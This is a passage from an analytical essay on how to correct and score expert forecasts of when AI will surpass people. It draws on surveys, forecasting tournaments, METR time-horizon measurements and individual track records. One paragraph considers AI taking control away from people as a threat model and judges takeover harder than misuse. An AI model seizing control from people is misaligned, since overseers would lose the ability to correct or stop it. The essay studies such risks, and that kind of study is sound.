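### Where the correction could go wrong

The hit rates may not carry over to AI. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that an expert's score on them does not predict performance in the expert's own field. The Delft questions are closer to real work, but most are about measurable quantities, not the dates of inventions. The nearest evidence on dates is Mullins's count of old forecasts, in which 37% of those about technology passed. That is less than half, so it gives no reason to use a smaller correction than 2.44.

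Widening also adds probability to early dates, which may be unjustified. With a σ of 1.03, the chance that AI would surpass people by the end of 2026 was 15%, compared with 0.6% for the original curve. It has not happened, which favours the original curve slightly, by 0.994 to 0.846, so a listener who had thought the two curves equally likely should now put 54% on the original. Someone with a specific reason to doubt very early dates, such as the time it takes to build data centres, could widen only the late side. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would then stay at 24%, and the chance of arrival after 2049 would be 17%.

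In at least one subject, experts' upper limits needed more correction than their lower ones. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, used estimates by seven Delft experts of how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. One expert's 90% intervals missed the true number 18 times. From all seven records, they estimated the correction for a new expert with no record. It multiplies the distance from the median to the lower end by 1.83 and the distance to the upper end by 5.07, and lowers the median by about a fifth. This turns "5 to 20 years" into a range from zero to about 59 years, with a median of 8. The lognormal calculation gives nearly the same result, with equivalent multipliers of 1.6 and 4.4, because a curve that is symmetrical in logarithms extends much further above the median than below it when measured in years. The agreement is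 reassuring, though the study covered only seven people and one unusual subject.

Even 2 to 54 years may leave too little room for surprises. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 forecasts from 40 panels and found that the average percentage error never stabilized as he added more forecasts, because larger errors kept appearing. One panel's average forecast was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. AI cannot surpass people that much sooner than forecast, but it could take that much longer, since it may never happen. If the listener assigns a 10% chance to "never", the chance that AI has still not surpassed people by the end of 2049 rises from 20% to 30%.

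An average correction will also be wrong for some individuals. To test whether differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and his co-authors randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were luck, the real experts' average score should have beaten the typical reshuffled one in about half of the 49 panels, but it did so in 42. Lin and Wang also found real differences between experts, but in their analysis these explained only about 13% of the variation in how far intervals missed, while chance explained about 69%. Both results can be true, because some experts are reliably better than others but it takes many answers to identify them. No AI researcher has given enough answers, so a listener has little choice but to use a multiplier taken from other people for Hinton, Bengio or Hassabis.

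A speaker who has already admitted to doubt may need less correction. Hinton gave his 2023 range "without much confidence", which fits a 50% interval better than a 90% one. Reading it as a 50% interval gives a σ of 1.03, the same as widening a 90% interval by a factor of 2.44. Doing both would correct for the same fault twice. Even 50% intervals tend to be too narrow, and in older experiments they contained the truth only 25 to 45% of the time. But correcting Hinton's range for the worst of those results would stretch it to between three months and 360 years, which is too wide to be useful. His disclaimer is a reason to stop at 1.03, whereas Bengio's stated 90% interval needs the full correction.

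Clemen and Lichtendahl also quote an old objection to adjusting experts' judgements at all. The statistician Leonard Savage warned that if experts suspect the listener of correcting their judgements, both may end up "on the escalator to perdition". An expert who expects the public to discount a warning may exaggerate it, and the public will then discount it further. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong reply, though they think most experts would welcome the correction. The danger is greater for a scientist speaking publicly than for an engineer on a private panel.

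Widening an expert's interval doesn't correct a misplaced median, and the median matters more than the width for decisions about the next few years. With σ at 1.03, a median of 10 years gives a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. That chance falls to 13% if experts in this field tend to expect things too early and the right median is 20 years, and rises to 45% if they tend to expect things too late and the right median is 5 years. All the corrections in the table together change the chance by only about five percentage points.

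## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

Simon's generation predicted human-level AI too early, but other forecasts of it can't yet show whether researchers expect advances too early or too late. Researchers and forecasters have also predicted many smaller results, such as test scores, and a good number of those predictions can now be checked.

### The 2012 comparison of experts and amateurs

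*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, compared 95 predictions and, because of a misread spreadsheet, reported that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI timelines, found the error, and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge it. The paper is therefore not evidence that Hinton's date is no more informative than a stranger's.

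The paper's data had a column headed "expert authority" but none showing who was an expert. The column apparently marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. It marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. An AI researcher who backed a date with a calculation therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch counted as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others.

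Armstrong then sorted the same data by the forecasters' occupations. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of the predictions put it 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% put it more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, for futurists 47% and 20%, and for everyone else 13% and 50%. The samples are small, but the groups look different.

This does not show which group was right. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to spend their careers on it, so their early dates may explain their choice of job. Hassabis and Legg, who founded a company to build such AI, belong to the group with the earliest dates. People in their position would be likely to give early dates whether or not human-level AI is close.

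### The 2016 survey of researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. They gave the number of years until each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that 10 were.

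The forecasts were modestly successful, with a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Someone who knew in advance that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done, but not which ones, could have scored 0.21 by answering 31% every time. But the researchers did know something about which tasks were more likely to be done, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks.

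He also tested whether the researchers' dates were too early or too late overall. Making every waiting time 1.5 times longer or shorter gave worse scores (0.26 or 0.27) than the original dates did. Companies may have reached some milestones without announcing them, in which case the researchers' dates were slightly too late. AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and controlling robots.

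The survey answers also depended on how the question was worded. The researchers gave a median of 10 years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, but a median probability of 27.5% when asked how likely this was within 10 years. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for a probability instead of a date produced a later forecast for five and an earlier one for two. Two scientists who seem to disagree about a date may therefore only have answered different questions.

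### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that left superforecasters and subject experts divided about AI after months of debate also included short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

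Four of the answers concerned what AI could do. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

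| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the better general forecasting record, were further off. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The four results are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts were better at forecasting AI, but counting the results as a single question gives odds of about 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted the groups equally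 should therefore now think there is about a three in four chance that the experts are better.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

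The forecasters were cautious about AI but too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A likely reason is that somebody has to finance and build a hydrogen plant, while an AI test score rises as soon as one company trains a better model.

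The institute had hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose long-term risk forecasts to trust. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and the risks that people expected by 2100 were all close to zero, so the participants who did best in 2022–2025 were about as worried about human extinction as the rest. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a weak link. The answers to more questions will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

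### Forecasts one year ahead

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress that year. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
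|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
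| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, as one would expect from people who followed AI closely and had to predict only a year ahead. They were nearly exact on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. Of the five tests, they were furthest off on hacking. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

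The forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the rest did, but they were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. As in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not help in choosing between long-term views. One reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades partly because he doubts that the tests measure progress towards it.

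The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Its publishers make about ten predictions for the next twelve months in each edition and grade them in the following one. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The 48% is near the top of the 35 to 50% range for older technology forecasts, but these predictions looked only a year ahead, and the publishers graded their own predictions.

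Its predictions about companies and products scored 75% with half credit, against 63% for research, 44% for hardware and 38% for investment. Some of these categories contain only four predictions, so the ranking is rough. It still matters for long-range timelines, because the pace of AI depends on chips and investment, where these specialists did worst. Most of the failures were about timing. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened only after the deadline.

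### The moving target of task length

Forecasters now argue most about time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects an AI to succeed half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and security. A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every two-hour job, and METR warns that real work is messier than its test tasks.

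In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. The record was then about five hours. Six weeks later, a new model raised it to about 12, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra raised her end-of-year forecast to over 100 hours.

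A panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made a similar mistake that spring. Between 20 April and 11 May, they forecast what the longest horizon at 80% reliability would be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

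The experts had therefore forecast a rise of only about 10% over the rest of the year. Yet horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, they would grow from 3.1 hours in May to about 6.5 hours by the end of December, nearly twice the panel's forecast. As in the tournament, the forecasters would have done better to extend the trend than to rely on their own judgement.

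Nobody can say exactly how large the final miss will be. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. The horizons were already uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the May result could be anywhere from 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Forecasts of the speed of improvement are therefore easier to score than forecasts of a particular level.

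Cotra scored ten further forecasts in August 2026. She had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks by 13 August, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple commercial-quality game. No AI had organised, or was close to organising, a 100-guest wedding, which was one of the harder tasks.

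The most striking of the harder tasks was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but mathematicians doubted that AI could explain its results well enough. That doubt is much weaker now. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles a decades-old problem about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). Cotra estimated that overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and practical organising roughly on schedule.

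### What individuals predicted

Well-known people have made fewer forecasts that anyone can score, but some had a date and a clear enough event.

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer beats the best human chess players | 2000 | Right, in 1997 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes for human in conversation | 2029 | Open |
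| Shane Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the job as a whole |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; true at Anthropic a year later |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No AI does more than four of ten listed tasks | End of 2025 | Right |

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been right about the direction but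 wrong about the timing.

Hinton was partly right about radiology, since AI does read some kinds of scan as well as specialists. But his forecast left out the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes choosing which scans to take, advising other doctors and answering for mistakes. A hospital that had acted on it would now be short of staff, because a radiologist takes many years to train. The forecast is the clearest case of a pioneer who understood what neural networks could do but misjudged the consequences. It is also the only one of Hinton's dated forecasts about AI whose deadline has passed.

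Kurzweil's chess forecast extended a measured trend in the strength of chess programs, and it was far better than Simon's 1957 guess. Kurzweil also has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on his claim about conversation, which runs until 2029. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges who had talked to a person and a model for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time, but the bet requires two-hour interviews.

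Legg has held the same date for longer than any other researcher discussed here. Around 2009 he wrote on his blog that human-level AI would most likely come in the 2020s. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he gave it a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The forecast looks good so far, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2018 and many researchers who once expected it much later have moved towards his date.

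Repeating the same date as it gets closer is a bolder forecast than it appears. Legg's 2011 curve gave a 45% chance that human-level AI would exist by the end of 2026. If it doesn't exist yet, the same curve leaves only a 7% chance that it arrives during 2027. He now gives a 65% chance before 2028, for an easier event. That figure is based almost entirely on what he has seen of recent systems, so his having "said 2028 all along" is little reason to trust it.

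Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata, who collects and judges AI predictions on LessWrong each year, marked this as false for September 2025. Commenters disagreed about whether he had meant lines of code, which are easy to produce in bulk, or useful code that companies adopt. Anthropic has since said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). So the claim came true at one company within a year of its deadline. A delay of up to a year would be a small error in a ten-year forecast, but here it made the wait up to three times his longest estimate of six months, and Mullins's test allows an error of only 30%.

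Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, was right about 2025. The ten tasks come from his bet with Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They include writing 10,000 lines of code without errors and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. One commenter thought that a model released in late 2025 could already manage the coding task. Marcus's forecast was also easy to get right, because people who bet against several large advances in a single year usually win. His best-known claim, the title of a 2022 essay, was that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He gave no date for it, so nobody can score it the same way.

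Of 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata judged, one was correct, one partly correct and nine wrong. Eight of the nine expected too much of AI. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Aidan McLau had put a 60% chance on a particular family of OpenAI models solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. They didn't, but one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The ninth, jessicata's own, underestimated AI by suggesting that a certain word puzzle might remain too hard for it. She points out that people who make striking predictions about the next year mostly expect AI to be impressive, so the list cannot show how forecasters in general perform.

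### Too slow on ability, too fast on use?

Whether forecasts overestimated or underestimated the pace of AI progress depends partly on who made them. Panels of experts and superforecasters, chosen before anyone knew their answers, underestimated it in the tournament and again in spring 2026. Individuals whose predictions spread because they were dramatic mostly overestimated it. Hinton's and Hassabis's dates also reach the public this way, through journalists, although neither man is as bold as Musk.

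The errors also depend on the subject. Forecasters underestimated AI most on written knowledge, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check an answer at once and a company can train a model on millions of attempts. They overestimated progress in robotics and how quickly AI would replace whole occupations. But they underestimated how quickly customers would buy AI. The leading companies' revenue was nearly twice what the 2025 forecasters expected, even though those forecasters already thought AI would transform the world.

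Tests that a computer can mark tend to exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own business, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. He estimates that extending METR's chart to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure inside Google (about 9 minutes).

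The 26.7 hours would also be nearly eight times what the spring panel expected for the end of the year. The same models can therefore make one forecast look far too slow and another far too fast, depending on whether the forecaster meant tests or work. Naam's comparison also has weaknesses, because it translates scores on other tests into METR's measure and includes little from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

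*AI 2027*, the most detailed scenario of rapid progress, also forecast faster progress than occurred. A group of forecasters who thought AI would soon automate AI research published it in April 2025. In August, commenters in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), noted that the record on the software-repair test was 75%, while the scenario called for 85% by the end of that month. The record was still 80.9% at the end of the year. One of the group's curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and 3.1 hours in May, so progress was only months behind the curve.

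For dangerous AI, it matters whether the harm needs one capable system or reliable work on a large scale. Someone who wants to break into computers or make a biological weapon needs AI for one purpose and can try repeatedly. Forecasters have predicted that AI would become capable of this kind of help later than it did. In the 2025 survey, they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high" that year, and OpenAI did. Its definition of "high" includes models that give meaningful help to a person with only basic training.

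Early in 2025, Brundage said that AI able to cause a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, would probably arrive that year. Jessicata judged this probably false because there was no strong sign of it. A forecast that such an incident would happen that year would have been wrong, but Brundage was forecasting what AI could do, and OpenAI's change of rating gives his forecast some support.

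Taking control away from people would be harder for AI. It would have to carry out long sequences of steps in unfamiliar situations, against opposition and with few serious mistakes. AI's performance at that kind of work still lags far behind its test scores. The scored forecasts are therefore a reason to expect misuse earlier than a typical expert does, but not a reason to shorten takeover timelines such as Christiano's three years.

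The mid-2023 forecast of "5 to 20 years" refers to AI surpassing people in general. If AI progresses 50% faster than the forecast assumed, as at the top of Cotra's range, the median falls from 10 years to 6.7. With a σ of 1.03 and no arrival by the end of 2026, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 rises from 28% to 38%. If progress is slower by the same factor, the median rises to 15 years and the chance falls to 19%. Cotra warns against mechanically shifting long-range forecasts in response to early milestones, because she chose tasks that are easy to define, which are easier for AI than most. Levermore's result supports her, since a shift of that size in either direction would have made the 2016 researchers' forecasts less accurate. A listener with no other information should leave the median at 10 years and treat anything from 19% to 38% as a reasonable figure for 2030.

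## Changes of mind, interests and shared sources

Most people who forecast AI have revised their dates several times since 2020. Their earlier dates help a listener judge the latest one, because a well-calibrated forecaster's views can change only in certain ways.

### What a revision reveals

Good forecasters change their minds when news arrives, but they should not expect their estimates to rise or fall on average. A forecaster who gives human-level AI by 2035 a 20% chance and fully expects to say 30% next year must already have reasons for a higher figure, so she should raise her estimate today. She can think a rise more likely than a fall only if the fall would be larger. For example, a 60% chance of moving to 30% and a 40% chance of moving to 5% average out at the 20% she gives now.

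This rule covers the probability of an event by a fixed date. A median date, however, moves later whenever time passes without the event. On the looser reading of "5 to 20 years", the median moved from mid-2033 to autumn 2035 simply because AI had not surpassed people by the end of 2026. A shift like that is no reason to trust a forecaster less.

Averaging also limits how often large revisions should happen. If someone gives AI a 5% chance of arriving before a certain date, the chance that they later raise this to 50% or more should be at most one in ten, because otherwise the average of their later figures would exceed 5%. A new median should therefore fall before the start of an old 90% interval at most one time in ten. When it does, the most likely explanation is that the old interval was too narrow.

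Hinton's change from a range of 30 to 50 years to one of 5 to 20 was larger than that. If he held the older view in 2018, that range ran from 2048 to 2068, and his 2023 range ended in 2043, five years before the old one began. If both were 90% intervals, his probability of AI surpassing people before 2048 rose from 5% to more than 95%, and a well-calibrated forecaster has at most a 1 in 19 chance of such a jump. If both were 50% intervals, it rose from 25% to more than 75%, and the chance is at most 1 in 3. He mentioned the older range only as he was abandoning it, and without a probability, so listeners should give him the benefit of the looser 50% reading, but they then have to read the 2023 range as loosely.

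Hinton's latest revision is smaller than it sounds. According to Amar Ujala (2026), an Indian newspaper, he said in November 2026 that AI could become smarter than people in three to ten years. On a lognormal curve, the median of that range is 5.5 years, or spring 2032. His 2023 forecast had a median of mid-2033, or autumn 2035 on the looser reading once 2026 had passed. So his central date moved one to three and a half years earlier, and the rest of the change from "5 to 20" to "3 to 10" reflects the passage of time. The "three" may not be his own, since Christiano gave the same figure that week.

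### Two forecasters who kept a record

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, worked on the *AI 2027* scenario and have published more of their past timelines than any of the laureates. The table gives their median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Most of these dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about 1.5 years reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

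| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Other forecasters changed their dates in the same directions. Amodei and users of the forecasting site Metaculus also moved to later dates during 2025, and the well-known forecasters who revised their dates in early 2026 moved to earlier ones.

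Lifland moved his timeline earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting two revisions in 2024 that the table leaves out. If each move were equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16, so he was probably reacting too slowly to news. But he moved his timeline later in July 2025, so a listener who expected a sixth move in the same direction would have been wrong.

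Kokotajlo's median moved later in 2025 by more than the passage of time can explain. In January 2025 it was about two and a half years away. With a σ of 1, a year without the event would have moved it nearly eight months later, but it moved almost three and a half years. He was reacting to news, including slower progress than his own scenario had described. In early 2026 he revised his forecast again because AI was writing software better than he had expected.

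The largest surprise came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

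A model that gave a 4% chance to something that happened three months later was probably overconfident, though events with a 4% chance do happen. The new dates could also change quickly. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

### When builders turn into critics

At the lectures in Toronto, Hinton admitted that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people, as Field reported. The extra weight a warning deserves for contradicting the speaker's earlier position depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a lifelong builder of AI would have a 60% chance of warning the public if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not. For a lifelong critic,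 the figures might be 95% and 90%. A listener who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real should raise that to 43% after hearing the builder's warning, but only to 21% after hearing the critic's.

This credit applies only once. Since 2023 Hinton has been the world's best-known critic of AI, so he would very probably have repeated his warning in 2026 whether or not the danger had grown. If he now said the danger had receded, that would be much stronger evidence. Similarly, Kokotajlo's 2025 shift to later dates deserves more credit than his 2026 shift to earlier ones, because it moved him away from 2027, the year he was publicly identified with.

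Much of the evidence that changed Hinton's mind was also public. According to 虎嗅网, he was struck in early 2023 by systems such as GPT-4 that could reason in several steps and explain jokes, and he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, though on a smaller scale. Someone who has used such systems and already taken their abilities into account should not count them again because they impressed Hinton. Hinton adds his interpretation of those abilities, and his decades of work on how networks learn give him an advantage in interpreting them.

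### Who gains from which date

Interests push the forecasts in several directions.

| Speaker | What an interest would favour |
|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Great abilities soon, and little danger under good management |
| Critic of today's AI | Late dates, since early ones would discredit years of criticism |
| Campaigner for regulation | Early dates and great danger |
| Person who has left a company | No salary to defend, but perhaps an audience that expects alarm |

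None of this shows that a speaker's interest changed the date they gave. The heads of AI companies may give early dates because doing so helps them raise money, or they may run AI companies because they expect dangerous AI soon. Armstrong's comparison of forecasters by occupation could not separate these explanations, and hardly anyone has published the data needed to do so.

Kokotajlo's record is a small natural experiment on whether an employer's interests affect a forecast. His median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he worked at OpenAI, and it was still 2027 in January 2025, about half a year after he had left on bad terms. If OpenAI's interests had been keeping his date early, it should have become later once he left. People at the AI companies also tell the AI Futures Project in private, as they say in public, that AI will soon do AI research by itself. That is some evidence that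 they are sincere, although their interests can still influence what they believe.

Results so far suggest that company leaders' dates are too early, but not wildly so. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that what company leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts predicted somewhat slower progress. The result partly vindicates Todd, who argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow.

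AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher verdict. By August, one of the five settled predictions on its list had come true, and Hinton, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman each had a failed prediction. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and gives no credit for those that come true late. It counts Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code as a failure, while Todd's scoring treats it as delayed by roughly the usual amount.

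Applying Todd's rule to Hassabis's "two to three years" means multiplying it by between 1 and 3. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7, which turns a median of 2.4 years into 4.2, or around the start of 2031. Todd's rule comes from forecasts about the next few months, so applying it to several years is a guess.

People with less to gain have not been more accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He adds that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw this progress, and that Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

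In 2021 Lifland also tried to discount for bias, assuming that people drawn to AI and AI safety lean towards short timelines. His median was then 2060. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two of the main tests.

Advocates may also choose numbers for their effect. After Huang objected that Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of human extinction came from neither science nor research, Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he gives the figure to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not as a prediction, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026). He argued that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. Hinton thus concedes much of Huang's objection, and his figure is better read as "far from negligible" than as the result of a precise calculation.

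### What insiders know

Company staff have evidence that outsiders lack. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November estimate, and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate surprised Lifland's team, who follow the companies as closely as anyone outside them. At least in that case, insiders could have known something that would have moved a well-informed outsider's date by a year or more.

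It is too early to judge the insiders' track record. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the chance of that at about 6%. With only months left, it will probably not arrive by then. But if Lifland and his co-authors are right about 2027, Anthropic will have been closer than most of its critics.

Employers also limit what researchers can say publicly. Kokotajlo wrote a well-regarded forecast of the years to 2026 before he joined OpenAI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that his job there restricted his public statements, so he did not publish the promised sequel until he had left. Staff who disagree with their company's public dates may be just as quiet. Former staff such as Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, can speak freely, but their inside knowledge goes out of date.

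The AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect full automation of software work by 2029, reasoning that if no one at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The argument is sound but weak, because the companies employ thousands of people and some of them would expect automation by 2029 in almost any circumstances.

### Which forecasts reach the public

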